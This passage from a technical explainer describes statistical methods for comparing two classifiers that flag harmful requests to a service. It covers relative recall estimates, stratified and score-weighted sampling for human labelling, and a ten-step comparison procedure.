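If that isn't possible, van de Ven and colleagues have an estimate that doesn't require equal prevalence. It requires running each classifier on the harmful requests that the other flags. In the example, B flags 600 of the 650 harmful requests that A flags (92.3%), and A flags 600 of the 847 that B flags (70.8%). Dividing 92.3% by 70.8% again gives 1.30. The two percentages could come from different weeks with different base rates, as long as the harmful requests were of the same kind.

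None of these methods gives the absolute lift of either classifier, because nobody has looked for harm among the requests that both let through.

### Which requests should reviewers label?

To estimate absolute recall or prevalence in real traffic, reviewers have to look at some unflagged requests. Random sampling is inefficient. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 requests contains no harmful ones 37% of the time.

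A stratified sample divides the traffic into groups and draws from each separately. Suppose the highest-scoring 1% of 10 million requests contains 850 of the 1,000 harmful ones. If reviewers label 5,000 requests from that 1%, they find about 42 harmful ones, enough to estimate precision to within about 30%.

If reviewers label another 5,000 of the remaining 9.9 million low-scoring requests, they will probably find no harmful ones. But that result is compatible with up to 5,940 missed harmful requests, and 5,940 misses would make recall 13% instead of 85%. To show that the classifier missed no more than 150, reviewers would need to label about 198,000 low-scoring requests without finding a harmful one.

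Score-weighted sampling, also called importance sampling, makes high-scoring requests more likely to enter the sample without dividing requests into separate groups. Each label is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, which keeps the estimate unbiased. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) compares these designs with a combination that divides the data into groups and samples by score within each.

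Each design was used to estimate how often a classifier was wrong. An efficiency of 8 in the table means the design was about as accurate as random sampling with eight times as many labels.

| Data | Error rate | Labels | Stratified | Score-weighted | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (images of digits) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
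| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

Stratified sampling did not help on MNIST, where errors were largely unrelated to the groups. It also allocated labels to groups in proportion to their size, whereas the example above gave half the labels to the top 1%. Score-weighted sampling was slightly worse than random sampling on the breast cancer data because the scores predicted the errors poorly. The combined design was usually the best of the three, though its margin of error overlaps with that of score-weighted sampling in several rows.

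Adaptive sampling, which uses early labels to decide what to label next, did even better on MNIST, with an efficiency of 10.3 at 100 labels. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro recommend their simpler method for teams that have to choose all the items at once. The rarest errors in their experiments were 44 times as common as a one-in-10,000 event, so the gains could be quite different for rare misuse.

Pinterest's experience suggests that score-weighted sampling works in production. At the same labelling budget, it raised the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11.4 times in three policy areas. But Dobi and colleagues also found in a simulation that favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. Weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, while weighting by its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself. The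 interval widens because a harmful item with a low score has almost no chance of being selected but gets an enormous weight if it is.

In a comparison of two classifiers, sampling by only one classifier's scores would make the estimate for the other noisier, because the sample would rarely include requests that only the other ranks highly. Sampling by the higher of the two scores, after putting both on the same scale, would be fairer.

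### A procedure for comparing two classifiers

1. Choose the unit (message, conversation or user), the definition of harm and the action that follows a flag. Decide whether the service will use a fixed threshold, a fixed share of traffic or a fixed number of reviews.

2. Write down a range of plausible base rates, such as one in 1,000 to one in a million. It can be wide.

3. Collect benign requests from recent traffic, and enough of them to produce about 100 false alarms at the strictest threshold of interest. For a false positive rate of 0.01%, that means a million. Collect several hundred harmful requests, including kinds that neither developer trained on.

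4. Run both classifiers on every request. Have experts recheck each supposedly benign request that either classifier flags and each supposedly harmful one that either misses, without telling them which classifier was involved.

5. Calculate recall and the false positive rate at each threshold, using all the data. Keep hard negatives and different types of attack separate, so that their proportions can change later.

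6. For each base rate in the range, find the threshold that each classifier would use, then calculate recall, precision and lift. Brabec and Machlica's correction does this for precision. Plot the results with the base rate on a logarithmic scale. If the value of a catch and the cost of a false alarm are known even roughly, plot the expected value of screening too.

7. Draw a new test set of the same size at random from the old one, allowing repeats and keeping both classifiers' scores for each request together. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each classifier wins at each base rate. If a classifier has no false alarms at a threshold, use the 3/n limit there instead, because redrawing the same requests can't produce any.

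8. Repeat the last two steps with more hard negatives, fewer blatant attacks and whatever other changes seem likely.

9. If the same classifier wins throughout, choose it. If the order changes at some base rate, find out which side of that rate the real traffic is on, which is easier than measuring the base rate exactly. If that is impossible, average the expected value over the plausible base rates, as Flores and colleagues suggest, giving more weight to the likelier ones.

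10. Before switching, run both classifiers on the same live traffic without acting on the results. Set them to flag the same share, and label a sample of the requests that only one of them flags.
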